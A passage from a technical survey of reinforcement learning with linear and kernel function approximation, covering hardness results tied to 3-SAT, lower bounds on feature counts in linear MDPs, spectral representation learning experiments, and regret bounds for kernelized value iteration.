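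Both constructions need a number of actions exponential in d. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work proved exponential lower bounds with only polynomially many actions, when the learner sees the features of only the states it samples.

### When every policy has a linear Q-function

Assuming linear Q^π rules out the hard environments above, and Weisz, György and Szepesvári proved that this assumption is enough for online learning with polynomially many episodes. They proved it by showing how close environments with linear Q^π are to linear MDPs.

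The range of a state is the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to the value, under any later policy. If two actions in state x have values that differ by α, the subtraction argument of Jin and colleagues, applied to the Q-functions of two policies that differ only in x, shows that P(x|s,a) is linear, with weights that grow as 1/α. The argument fails only for states whose range is close to zero.

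A learner that knew which states were low-range could skip them by taking a fixed action in each and adding up the rewards until it reached a state where the choice of action matters. With the low-range states skipped, the environment is a linear MDP. In the example that gives a reward of 1 now or 1 later, no choice matters, so the learner can skip every state.

Weisz and colleagues' algorithm, SkippyEleanor, has to guess which states to skip. For each step, it keeps an ellipsoid that contains the weight vectors of all policies and uses it to estimate ranges. If the data contradict the guess, it shrinks the ellipsoid and tries again. To explore, it uses a version of Eleanor, a 2020 algorithm by Zanette and colleagues. Eleanor chooses the most optimistic weights for the whole episode that are consistent with the data, instead of adding a bonus to each action. The number of episodes grows as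 1/ε², but each round requires solving an optimization problem for which no efficient method is known.

Ke and colleagues removed this obstacle for deterministic transitions with an algorithm called Frozen Policy Iteration. The starting state and the rewards may still be random. Many standard test environments for robot control fit this setting, because the only randomness in their dynamics is the starting position.

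At each state, the agent checks whether its data cover all the available actions, meaning that √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is at most ε for each. If they do, it takes the greedy action. Otherwise, it takes an uncovered action. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action and stores the total reward from that step onwards as a sample of that action's value. It discards everything else from the episode.

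This rule keeps old data valid. A total reward depends on the policy the agent followed afterwards, so improving the policy would normally make earlier samples out of date. Here, after the stored action, the agent passed only through well-covered states, where the algorithm freezes its policy. Since the transitions are deterministic, taking the same action in the same state would lead down the same path again. With random transitions, the agent might land in a state it had not yet covered.

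Each stored pair has φᵀΛ⁻¹φ above ε², so by the elliptical potential lemma the agent stores at most 2d/ε² samples per step, up to a logarithmic factor. The regret is of order dH³√K, which has the best possible dependence on d and K when H = 1. For random transitions, Ke and colleagues know of no algorithm that is efficient in both episodes and computation. A 2025 algorithm by Mhammedi comes closest, but it must repeatedly solve a classification problem that can be NP-hard.

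### When backups of linear functions are linear

Under Bellman completeness, Eleanor also needs only polynomially many episodes, but it has the same computational problem. LSVI-UCB needs less computation, but its guarantee does not carry over, because its exploration bonus makes the action-value estimates nonlinear and completeness applies only to linear ones.

Efficient algorithms exist for special cases. Golowich and Moitra gave one in 2024 for environments with few actions, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. It also assumes a bound on the weights of the Q-functions, which can be very large even when the values are small. An earlier algorithm by Zanette and colleagues requires that, for every direction in feature space, some policy can reach it. Wu and colleagues' algorithm handles deterministic transitions, but only if the learner can maximize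 a linear function over the features of all states at once.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo remove that last requirement. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, as LSVI-UCB does, so the whole algorithm is efficient when there are finitely many actions. It works forward through the episode and, for each step, builds a set of d policies such that every reachable feature vector is a combination of theirs with bounded coefficients.

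To add a policy to this set, the learner must find one that goes as far as possible in a given direction of feature space. This is a planning problem with an artificial reward that the learner knows exactly. Such problems are much easier when transitions are deterministic, because after one visit to a state-action pair the learner knows the next state and can compute the exact backup of any known function at that pair. Since the backup is linear in the features, visits to d pairs with linearly independent features determine it for every reachable pair.

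The real rewards are noisy, so the algorithm first estimates their weights at each step by regression, then plans as if the estimates were exact. It therefore never has to estimate the weights of a Q-function from noisy data, so Mhammedi and colleagues do not need to assume that those weights are bounded. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions.

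Results are stronger for learning from a fixed dataset. In 2024 Golowich and Moitra gave a computationally efficient offline algorithm that works with random transitions. It finds a policy nearly as good as any that the dataset covers well, the same kind of guarantee that pessimistic value iteration gives in linear MDPs. If completeness holds only approximately, the policy's shortfall grows with the square root of the inherent Bellman error, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this. Ignoring other factors, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 can lead to a shortfall of 0.1.

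### Few samples, but too much computation

Fast algorithms for these assumptions may simply not have been found yet, but for a closely related assumption there is strong evidence that none exists. If both Q⋆ and V⋆ are linear in known features and the number of actions is a small constant, polynomially many samples are enough to find a good policy. In 2022 Kane and co-authors proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in this setting unless NP = RP, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. RP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with only one-sided errors, and most computer scientists believe that it is smaller than NP.

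The proof encodes the 3-SAT problem as an environment. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or". Each state of the environment is an assignment w, written as zeros and ones. The agent can flip one variable from the first clause that w violates. It receives its reward when it reaches a satisfying assignment w⋆ or runs out of time, and the reward is more likely the sooner it succeeds.

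The optimal value depends on how many variables still differ from w⋆, which is

Σᵢ (wᵢ + wᵢ⋆ − 2wᵢwᵢ⋆)

This number is linear in w, with unknown weights that depend on w⋆. Kane and co-authors choose the rewards so that the optimal value is a low-degree polynomial in this number. The optimal value is then linear in features that are products of a few entries of w, which the learner can compute without knowing w⋆.

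To solve the 3-SAT formula, one can now run the learning algorithm in a simulated environment. The transitions depend only on the clauses. The reward for running out of time depends on w⋆, but it is so rarely nonzero that the simulator can always return 0 and almost never affect the algorithm. A fast learning algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. The noise in the rewards is essential, because given the exact average reward, a learner could work out w⋆. Without noise, the problem takes only about dH operations.

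Kane, Liu and colleagues strengthened the result in 2023. Their theorem rules out algorithms whose running time is below roughly

exp(min(d, H)^(1/4))

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A second theorem replaces this with exp(√H) when d is at least about H^(log H), which nearly matches the best known algorithm. Both theorems assume the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, by which every randomized algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

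That hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is deterministic, so the randomized version of the hypothesis is also false. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as about n·log log n/√(log n).

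The two theorems of Kane and colleagues have therefore lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true. The translation from 3-SAT to reinforcement learning is still valid, so a fast enough learning algorithm would still give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The new algorithms reduce the exponent only by a factor smaller than log n. If 3-SAT needs time 2^(n/(log n)^c) for some constant c, which nobody has disproved, the same translation gives the same lower bounds with somewhat larger logarithmic factors. That assumption about 3-SAT would be a new conjecture, and so far it has much less support than the old one had.

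The 2022 result is unaffected, because it assumes only that NP and RP differ, and the new algorithms are still far from running in polynomial time. A proof that P = NP would refute that assumption by making NP equal to RP, but in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

The refutation has no practical effect on these learning problems either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

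Weakening the linear Q^π assumption even slightly can also make learning hard. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) assumes linear Q-functions only for a given set of policies, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. This is computationally hard for sets of greedy policies and for sets of softmax policies, which choose higher-scoring actions with higher probability.

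## Which environments are linear MDPs with few features?

The guarantees for linear MDPs replace the number of states, S, with the number of features, d, so they help only when d is much smaller than S. In a linear MDP, d is at least the rank of the transition table. *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* (Lee and Oh, 2024) proves that this rank is large whenever each action can lead to only a few states. Most mazes, board games and robot control problems have this property.

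### How far one step can reach

Let U be the largest number of states that a single action, taken in a single state, can lead to. Lee and Oh's theorem is that

d ≥ ⌊S/U⌋

as long as every state is a possible next state of at least one state-action pair. To prove it, pick any pair, which can lead to at most U states. As long as some state is out of reach of all the pairs picked so far, add a pair that can lead to it. Each addition covers at most U new states, so covering all S takes at least S/U pairs. Every new pair gives positive probability to a state that has probability zero under all the earlier pairs. Its row in the transition table therefore cannot be a combination of the earlier rows. The picked rows are linearly independent, and the rank is at least their number.

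In a gridworld, an agent stays where it is or moves to one of four neighbouring cells, so U = 5. A grid of 100 × 100 cells therefore needs at least 2,000 features. If every move always succeeds, U = 1 and the grid needs at least 10,000 features, one per cell. For the transitions, 10,000 features are also enough, because the feature vector of a state-action pair can mark the cell it leads to.

With this many features, the regret guarantees for linear methods beat the tabular benchmark only on small grids. LSVI-UCB's regret bound is below the benchmark only if d³H is less than SA. With five actions and d at least S/5, that requires S²H < 625, so for H = 10 the grid can have at most seven cells. Even the best possible rate for linear MDPs, d√(H³K), is below the benchmark only if the grid has fewer than 125 cells.

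For Go, Lee and Oh assume about 10^400 states and fewer than 361 possible next states after each move, and conclude that the number of features d must be at least 2.5 × 10^397. Their number of states is too high. Tromp and Farnebäck's exact count of legal positions lowers the bound to about 6 × 10^167, which is still far too large to be practical.

If there are infinitely many states and U is finite, then d is infinite. This applies to any robot simulator with continuous states and deterministic physics, where U = 1. If noise spreads the next state over a region, the bound uses volumes instead of state counts. Lee and Oh's Corollary 3 gives d > 2^p · Vol(S)/Vol(U) − 1, where p is the dimension of the state space and Vol(U) is the largest volume that one action can reach. The factor 2^p is an algebra error, and their derivation leads to 2^(−p). For example, if the next state is uniform over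 the whole space whatever the agent does, one feature is enough, but the printed formula gives d > 2^p − 1.

Picking state-action pairs one at a time gives a simpler bound, d ≥ Vol(S)/Vol(U), provided every region of positive volume can be reached in one step from some pair. Suppose six numbers describe a robot's state, and one step can move each number anywhere within a window one-tenth as wide as its full range. Then Vol(S)/Vol(U) is 10⁶, so d is at least a million.

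### Environments that need few features

d can be small only if single actions can lead to a large share of all states. In the extreme case, the next state has the same distribution whatever the agent does, and one feature describes the transitions. This is true of a shop that makes an offer to each customer, if the offer has no effect on who comes in next. If an agent instead chooses one of three stacked decks and receives five cards from it, there are 2,598,960 possible hands, but three features are enough because the distribution of the next hand depends only on the chosen deck.

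Both are cases of the model with d hidden types, in which each action mixes a few fixed next-state distributions. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) notes that requiring nonnegative features essentially reduces a linear MDP to this kind of model, known since the 1990s as soft state aggregation. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Agarwal and co-authors that hidden types may need exponentially more dimensions than features that can be negative to describe the same transitions.

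If the reward function is known, the learner can simply add it as one more feature, as *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) notes.

A wide reach does not guarantee a small d. If each move in a gridworld succeeds half the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random cell, then U = S and the lower bound is only 1, but the transition table still has rank S.

As Lee and Oh stress, this does not contradict the regret bounds for linear MDPs, which hold for every d. But in most familiar environments d grows with S, so the bounds are not really independent of the number of states. The lower bound on d also applies only to linear transitions. In the deterministic example from the last section, with a reward of 1 now or later, every policy's Q-function is linear in a single feature.

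Lee and Oh avoid the problem by exploiting repetition in the environment. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, an agent swims left or right along a row of states against a current. With 100 states, U is 3 and the transition table has full rank, so d = 100. But the 98 inner states all behave in the same way, so a learner that knows this needs to learn only three local models, one for the inner states and one for each end. The regret bound for their algorithm, UC-HRL, replaces d^(3/2) with the same power of the number of features per local model, times the square root of the number of models. In this example, the factor drops from 1,000 to 9. The algorithm must know in advance which parts of the environment are alike. In tests on a similar problem with up to 20 states, it learned faster than LSVI-UCB, and its advantage grew as the structure repeated more often.

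### When linearity holds only approximately

An environment that needs a huge d for an exact description might still be close to a linear MDP with few features. Jin and colleagues cover this case. They call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if there are measures μₕ and weights θₕ such that, for every state-action pair, φ(s,a)·μₕ is within ζ of the true next-state distribution in total variation and φ(s,a)·θₕ is within ζ of the true reward. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of states. With a suitable bonus, the regret of LSVI-UCB is then at most of order

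√(d³H³T) + ζdHT

up to logarithms. The second term comes from a bonus that never vanishes. To stay optimistic, the algorithm has to increase β by about ζH√(kd) in episode k, since errors in all the recorded targets could push the regression in the same direction. The factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) shrinks like √(d/k) on average, so their product settles at about ζdH per step, or ζdH² per episode.

The total reward in an episode is at most H, so the extra loss is a fraction ζdH of the maximum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum if ζ is at most 0.1/(dH). That is 0.001 for d = H = 10, and one in a million for d = 1,000 and H = 100. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

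The requirement applies to every state-action pair, even those the agent rarely visits. Suppose a door opens only if the agent holds a key, but the features don't record whether it has the key. Walking into the door then has the same feature vector with and without the key, but leads to different states. Any single prediction is at least 1/2 away from one of the two outcomes, so ζ is at least 1/2 even if the features are perfect everywhere else.

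When transitions are deterministic, allowing an error ζ below 1/2 does not reduce d. For each state, pick a pair that leads to it. In the approximate table, that pair's entry for this state must be larger than the sum of the absolute values of its other entries, because otherwise the row would be at least 1/2 away from the true one. The chosen rows therefore form a strictly diagonally dominant square matrix, which is invertible, so d is still at least S.

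The same argument works for a gridworld in which moves can fail. One can choose about S/5 cells whose plus-shaped neighbourhoods cover the grid without overlapping, except at the edges. Merging the columns for each neighbourhood into one gives a matrix with dominant diagonal entries, so d is at least about S/5. A tiny chance of jumping anywhere on the grid would make the original bound trivial by raising U to S, but it would barely change this bound.

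Approximation helps when noise makes the outcomes of similar actions overlap. Suppose the next state is a number, f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and f varies over a range of 10σ. No finite number of features describes these transitions exactly, but interpolating between anchor points spaced xσ apart along the range approximates them. If f(s,a) lies 30% of the way from one anchor to the next, the feature vector of (s,a) is 0.7 and 0.3 at those two anchors and 0 elsewhere. The error ζ is then about 0.06x², and the number of features d is about 10/x. For H = 10, keeping ζdH below 0.1 takes about 600 features, which gives ζ ≈ 0.00002.

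If the state consists of two such numbers, this method never succeeds. The error still falls in proportion to x², but the number of features grows as 1/x², so ζd stays near 10 when it needs to be 0.01. Adding features reduces ζd only if the error falls faster than d grows. Smoother features do better, because Gaussian noise makes the transition probabilities vary smoothly with f.

### Learning the features from data

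In practice, the learner does not start with a suitable feature map. In a low-rank MDP, it must find φ within a set of candidates, such as the functions a given neural network can represent. Learning φ removes the need to design it by hand but does not change the rank of the transition table, so the lower bound S/U also holds for low-rank MDPs.

Gao and colleagues survey algorithms for this problem and call them spectral because the best features are related to the singular vectors of the transition table. At every time step of their general algorithm, the agent acts with its current policy and stores the transition. It then updates two networks, φ and ν, so that φ(s,a) and ν(s′) together predict which next states follow each state-action pair, and it fits the reward from φ. Next it updates a Q-function built on φ by temporal-difference learning, without changing φ. Finally, it shifts the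 policy towards actions with higher Q-values. An exploration bonus is optional.

Gao and colleagues state that, with a properly chosen bonus, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with high probability after a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1−γ), the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The theorem does not give the exponents. The set of candidates must be finite and contain the true factorization. The theorem allows infinitely many features if their importance, measured by the eigenvalues of a kernel, falls quickly enough. Unlike the guarantee for LSVI-UCB, this one depends on the number of actions, so it gives no bound for robots with continuous actions, which are the main application.

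Updating φ and ν is the difficult step. The natural approach is to maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions, but the predicted probabilities must sum to 1 for each pair, and checking this requires an integral over all states. Contrastive methods avoid the integral by comparing true next states with random ones. One of them, Speder, minimizes the average of

(φ(s,a)·ν(s⁻))² − 2φ(s,a)·ν(s⁺)

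where s⁺ is the state that actually followed (s,a) and s⁻ is a state drawn at random from the data. Completing the square shows that, up to a constant, this equals the average squared difference between φ(s,a)·ν(s′) and the ratio P(s′|s,a)/P(s′), where P(s′) is the overall frequency of s′ in the data. A perfect minimizer with d features therefore captures the d most important directions of a rescaled transition table. The corresponding measures are μ(s′) = P(s′)ν(s′), so the result is a linear MDP.

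This loss averages over the data, while Jin and colleagues' theorem requires a small error at every state-action pair. A network can reach a low loss and still be badly wrong about pairs the agent has rarely tried, which are the ones that matter for exploration.

### How learned features perform

Gao and colleagues tested four spectral methods on 27 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. All four were built on TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained for a million frames. They generally did better than plain TD3, especially on the complex humanoid and dog robots. Speder, the only one with a finite number of linear features, performed worst.

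The two best methods, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR, instead make P(s′|s,a) proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·ν(s′)). This model is also linear, but in infinitely many features, because the exponential can be written using a Gaussian kernel. The algorithms approximate these features with sines and cosines of φ, and the Q-function becomes a small nonlinear network. Gao and colleagues suggest that Speder did worse because finitely many features lose information about the dynamics and the values. This fits the lower bound, since no finite d is exact for deterministic physics with continuous states.

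They also trained the features on the temporal-difference error, which is unnecessary in the exact theory. This improved the results on every task they tried, probably because the finite approximation had dropped directions needed to represent the values.

*Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Li, 2026) imposes more structure. Its method, FaStR, learns one encoder for states and another for actions and multiplies their outputs entry by entry to form φ(s,a). The table gives mean returns over eight runs, out of a maximum of 1,000, on tasks with 6 to 38 action dimensions. SAC learns no separate representation, TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model, and CTRL-SR uses a single encoder for states and actions.

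| Method | Cheetah run (6) | Humanoid walk (21) | Humanoid run (21) | Dog run (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 885 | 229 | 88 | 67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 933 | 589 | 161 | 181 |
| CTRL-SR | 898 | 394 | 118 | 505 |
| FaStR | 899 | 591 | 174 | 538 |

FaStR had the highest mean return on all five tasks with at least 21 action dimensions, though its lead over TD-MPC2 was small on two of the humanoid tasks. On seven other tasks, each with at most five action dimensions, FaStR matched CTRL-SR on five and did worse on two.

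Wu and Li also prove that, if the factored form is exact, the squared error of the learned model after n transitions is at most of order n^(−1/D), where D is the larger of the state and action dimensions. Their bound for a single joint encoder replaces D with the sum of the two dimensions. The dog robot has 223 state dimensions and 38 action dimensions so, ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 10^446 transitions with the factored encoder and 10^522 with the joint one. The agents in the experiments learned from a million frames, so the theorem cannot explain their success.

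*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an algorithm that aims for linear values more directly, without modelling the full distribution of next states. It relies on the fact that if the reward and the expected features of the next state-action pair are both linear in the current features, then the current policy's Q-function is linear too. This condition is much weaker than a linear MDP, which requires the expected value of every function of the next state to be linear in the features. The lower bound S/U does not apply to this condition.

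The exact version of this training objective is unstable, partly because its target changes with the policy. MR.Q therefore predicts only the features of the next state and feeds the learned features into a nonlinear value network. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it with one set of hyperparameters in 118 environments. It did best on the Control Suite, both from joint positions and from images. It did slightly worse than TD7, a specialized algorithm, on another set of robot tasks, and worse than DreamerV3, a much larger model-based system, on Atari games.

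They then replaced the nonlinear value network with a linear one. On the Control Suite tasks with joint positions, the average score fell by 0.58, where the maximum score is 1. Restoring the exact objective as well increased the drop to 0.72, although that objective would give linear values if training could fully minimize it. Training the features only through the value network, without predicting rewards and next states, lowered the score by 0.19. Linear prediction is therefore useful for training the features, but a linear value function on top of them is not good enough. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) also trains features in which the value is nearly linear, then puts a nonlinear function on top.

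MR.Q explores by adding random noise to its actions. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it is not equipped for hard exploration tasks, which the optimistic algorithms for linear MDPs were designed to solve.

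## What happens when the number of features is infinite?

If the next state is a number f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise, an exact linear description needs infinitely many features, although most of them hardly affect the outcome. The regret bound for LSVI-UCB grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of features, so it gives no guarantee here. Kernel methods replace d with a measure of how many features matter after K episodes. The guarantee holds almost unchanged if this measure grows slowly with K, but the original proof fails if it grows as a power of K. Researchers did not find the best possible rate in that case until 2026.

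### Regression without writing down the features

LSVI-UCB uses the features in two calculations, the ridge regression and the bonus, and both need only inner products of feature vectors. Write z for a state-action pair and k(z,z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′) for the kernel. Suppose the learner has recorded n pairs z₁, …, zₙ with regression targets y. Let G be the n × n matrix with entries k(zᵢ,zⱼ), and let g(z) be the list of the n numbers k(z,zᵢ). The prediction at z is then

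g(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y

and the quantity under the square root in the bonus is

φ(z)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(z) = [k(z,z) − g(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g(z)] / λ

The right-hand side no longer contains the d × d matrix, so d can be infinite as long as the learner can compute k. For example, the exponential kernel, k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z−z′‖/ℓ), corresponds to infinitely many features but can be computed directly from this formula. It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows beyond the length scale ℓ.

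The same formulas appear in Gaussian process regression, which treats the unknown function as a random draw with covariance k. The prediction is the posterior mean, and the square root of the bracket is the posterior standard deviation. If λ = 1 and the agent has visited one state-action pair 99 times and no others, the standard deviation under the exponential kernel is 0.1 at that pair, 0.44 at a distance of ℓ/10 and 0.93 at a distance of ℓ.

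Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, used these formulas in least-squares value iteration and called the algorithm KOVI, for kernelized optimistic least-squares value iteration. KOVI otherwise works like LSVI-UCB, and the two are the same when there are finitely many features. KOVI's running time is polynomial in K and H if the number of actions is finite.

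### A norm that measures roughness

A kernel method can represent functions of the form f(z) = w·φ(z), where w may have infinitely many entries but must have finite length. These functions form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f, and a bound on ‖f‖ replaces the bound on ‖w‖ used in the linear case.

Mercer's theorem shows what this norm measures. Under mild conditions,

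k(z,z′) = Σⱼ σⱼψⱼ(z)ψⱼ(z′)

where the eigenfunctions ψⱼ are orthonormal and the eigenvalues σⱼ decrease towards zero. The features are √σⱼ·ψⱼ, and the function Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ has norm √(Σⱼ cⱼ²/σⱼ). A component along an eigenfunction with a tiny eigenvalue therefore adds a great deal to the norm. For the usual kernels, these are the components that oscillate fastest, so a bound on the norm is a bound on roughness.

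Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions must be, and the exponential kernel is the case ν = 1/2. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses the rule that a bump of height ε and width w has norm of order ε·w^(−ν). A bump of height 1 and width 0.01 then has norm about 10 when ν = 1/2 and about 100,000 when ν = 5/2.

### The kernel form of a linear MDP

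KOVI needs an assumption about the environment that matches the one for LSVI-UCB. Yang and colleagues assume that the Bellman backup of every function with values between 0 and H lies in the RKHS and has norm at most R·H for some constant R. As in the linear case, the assumption covers every such function, including those outside the RKHS.

A condition on the transitions is enough to guarantee closure. Suppose that the reward has norm at most 1 and that, for each next state s′, the probability density Pₕ(s′|z), as a function of z, also has norm at most 1. The backup of V is the reward plus the integral of V(s′)Pₕ(s′|·) over next states. If the state space has volume 1, the triangle inequality limits its norm to H + 1. Vakili (2024), in *Open Problem*, presents this as the natural extension of the linear MDP, since one can write

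Pₕ(s′|z) = φ(z)·Ψₕ(s′)

with an unknown vector Ψₕ(s′) that may be infinitely long. With a linear kernel on d features, the linear MDP comes back as a special case.

The condition is strict because it limits how concentrated the next-state distribution can be. When k(z,z) is at most 1, no function in the RKHS exceeds its norm at any point, so densities with norm at most B never exceed B. If the state space has volume 1, every action must therefore spread the next state over at least a fraction 1/B of it. With B = 1, the next state is uniformly distributed whatever the agent does. Hu and Simchi-Levi allow any bound B, but no finite B permits deterministic transitions, which put all the probability on a single point.

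For continuous kernels, closure alone rules out deterministic transitions unless every input leads to the same next state. Let V be 1 at one reachable state and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value jumps between 0 and 1 as z varies, but every function in the RKHS is continuous. Noisy physics can satisfy the condition with a large B. For the robot described by six numbers, each moving within a window one-tenth as wide as its range, B must be at least a million. This equals the earlier lower bound on the number of features, so the kernel replaces a large dimension with a large norm.

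### Information gain in place of d

The elliptical potential lemma rests on the logarithm of a determinant, which still makes sense when d is infinite. The information gain is

Γ = max ½·log det(I + G/λ)

where the maximum runs over all choices of K inputs. With d features of length at most 1 and λ = 1, it is at most (d/2)·log(1 + K/d), or about 46 for d = 10 and K = 100,000.

When the number of features is infinite, Γ depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. K observations give useful information about a direction with eigenvalue σⱼ only if K·σⱼ is larger than about λ. If σⱼ falls as j^(−p), about K^(1/p) directions meet this condition, and Γ grows at that rate. Matérn kernels have p = 1 + 2ν/D, so for ν = 1/2 and D = 5, Γ is of order K^(5/6), which is about 15,000 for K = 100,000.

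Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

Regret(K) ≤ 5βH·√(KΓ)

where β must satisfy

(β/H)² ≥ 8Γ + 8·log N + smaller terms

and N is the number of functions in the grid of the covering argument. The regret is thus of order H²·[Γ + √(Γ·log N)]·√K, up to logarithms. In the linear case Γ is about d and log N about d², which gives √(d³H⁴K), the bound for LSVI-UCB. When H = 1 the learner has no next state to estimate, so log N drops out and the bound becomes Γ√K, the known result for kernel bandits.

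The table shows the three kinds of spectrum that Yang and colleagues consider. In the two infinite cases, they also assume a technical condition on the size of the eigenfunctions.

| Eigenvalues | Example | Information gain | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero after the first d | Linear MDP | d, up to logarithms | H²√(d³K), up to logarithms |
| Exponential decay | Squared exponential kernel | (log K)^(D+1) | H²·(log K)^(1+1.5D)·√K |
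| Decay as j^(−p) | Matérn kernel | about K^(1/p) | sublinear only when p is large |

In the exponential case, the infinite number of features adds only logarithmic factors to the bound, but the power of the logarithm is large. For D = 5 the factor is (log K)^8.5, which is about five billion after a million episodes. Ignoring constants and H, the bound falls below K only after more than 10^31 episodes.

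### Why slow decay breaks the proof

When eigenvalues decay polynomially, the grid of value functions is a larger problem than information gain, because a finer grid has to resolve more of the infinitely many directions. In linear MDPs, log N grows only logarithmically as the grid becomes finer. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) contrasts this with Matérn kernels, for which its bound on log N grows as a power of the fineness. With the spacing H/K that Yang and colleagues use, the bound is of order (βK/H)^(2D/ν) or more.

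The circular condition on β was harmless in the linear case, where β entered only through a logarithm. Here it enters as a power, and the condition becomes, up to constants,

β/H ≥ (βK/H)^(D/ν)

If ν ≤ D, the right side is at least βK/H, so no β satisfies the condition. If ν > D, the smallest solution is K^(D/(ν−D)), and the regret bound is sublinear only if ν > 3D. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023), in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds*, point out that Yang and colleagues' corollary requires at least ν > D(D+1)/2. For D = 5, both thresholds are 15, so the theory would cover only extremely smooth environments.

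Later papers attribute a better rate for Matérn kernels to KOVI, K^((ν+3D/2)/(2ν+D)). This is the first term of the bound, Γ√K, without the covering-number term. When D ≥ 2ν, even this rate is not sublinear, so the bound is vacuous.

The difficulty comes from the targets. For a single fixed value function, Vakili notes, β of order √Γ is enough. Chowdhury and Oliveira (2023) avoid the problem by assuming that all the optimistic value functions lie in an RKHS with bounded norm, which Vakili considers unrealistic. A learner can also avoid it by modelling the dynamics directly. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) assume that the next state is a fixed unknown function plus Gaussian noise, and bound the regret averaged over a prior on that function.

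### A claimed solution and a gap in its proof

In 2023, Vakili and Olkhovskaya reported regret of order H²·K^((ν+D)/(2ν+D)) for Matérn kernels. This exponent is the best possible for kernel bandits, in which the learner picks any point of a D-dimensional space and observes a noisy reward. Their algorithm divides the state-action space into cells, which get smaller as data accumulate, and runs a separate kernel regression in each. Functions of bounded norm vary little within a small cell. The kernel's eigenvalues on a cell shrink in proportion to the side length raised to the power 2ν, so few directions matter there.

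The problem is in the proof of the confidence bound, which uses a grid of value functions that is accurate only within one cell. The regression target for a transition that starts in the cell contains the value of the next state, which may lie anywhere. Two value functions that agree inside the cell can differ widely at that next state, so accuracy inside the cell does not bound the error in the target. Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, reported that they could not verify the result and described this issue in an appendix. Vakili has since accepted the criticism, and his 2026 paper with Pavlovic and Zhao states that the bound does not follow from the derivation.

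In 2024 Vakili posed the question again as an open problem. He asked whether any algorithm has sublinear regret under the kernel assumption on transitions, and how slowly regret can grow.

### Sublinear regret through local polynomials

Maran and colleagues divide the D-dimensional state-action space into cells of side η and approximate each Bellman backup in each cell by a Taylor polynomial. If the backups have smoothness ν, the error is of order η^ν. There are about η^(−D) cells, each with its own coefficients, so the result is a linear model with about η^(−D) features that approximately satisfies Bellman completeness.

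Applying the algorithm Eleanor to this model gives regret of order

η^(−D)·√K + η^(−D/2)·η^ν·K

for a fixed horizon. The second term is the price of the approximation error, which the number of features multiplies. If D is larger than 2ν, smaller cells make this term larger, and the bound is vacuous. Maran and colleagues' algorithm, CINDERELLA, runs a separate regression in each cell, and their analysis removes the factor η^(−D/2). Balancing the two remaining terms gives η = K^(−1/(2ν+2D)) and regret of order

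K^((ν+2D)/(2ν+2D))

This exponent is below 1 for every positive ν and every D. Like Eleanor, however, the algorithm has no known polynomial-time implementation.

The result needs the backup of every bounded function to be smooth, the same kind of closure that KOVI needs. A weaker assumption, that backups of smooth functions are smooth, covers Lipschitz MDPs, in which similar state-action pairs have similar rewards and next-state distributions. It therefore allows many deterministic environments. But Maran and colleagues cite their earlier regret lower bound of order 2^H·K^((D+1)/(D+2)) for Lipschitz MDPs, so the worst-case regret under this assumption is exponential in the horizon.

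### The best possible rate

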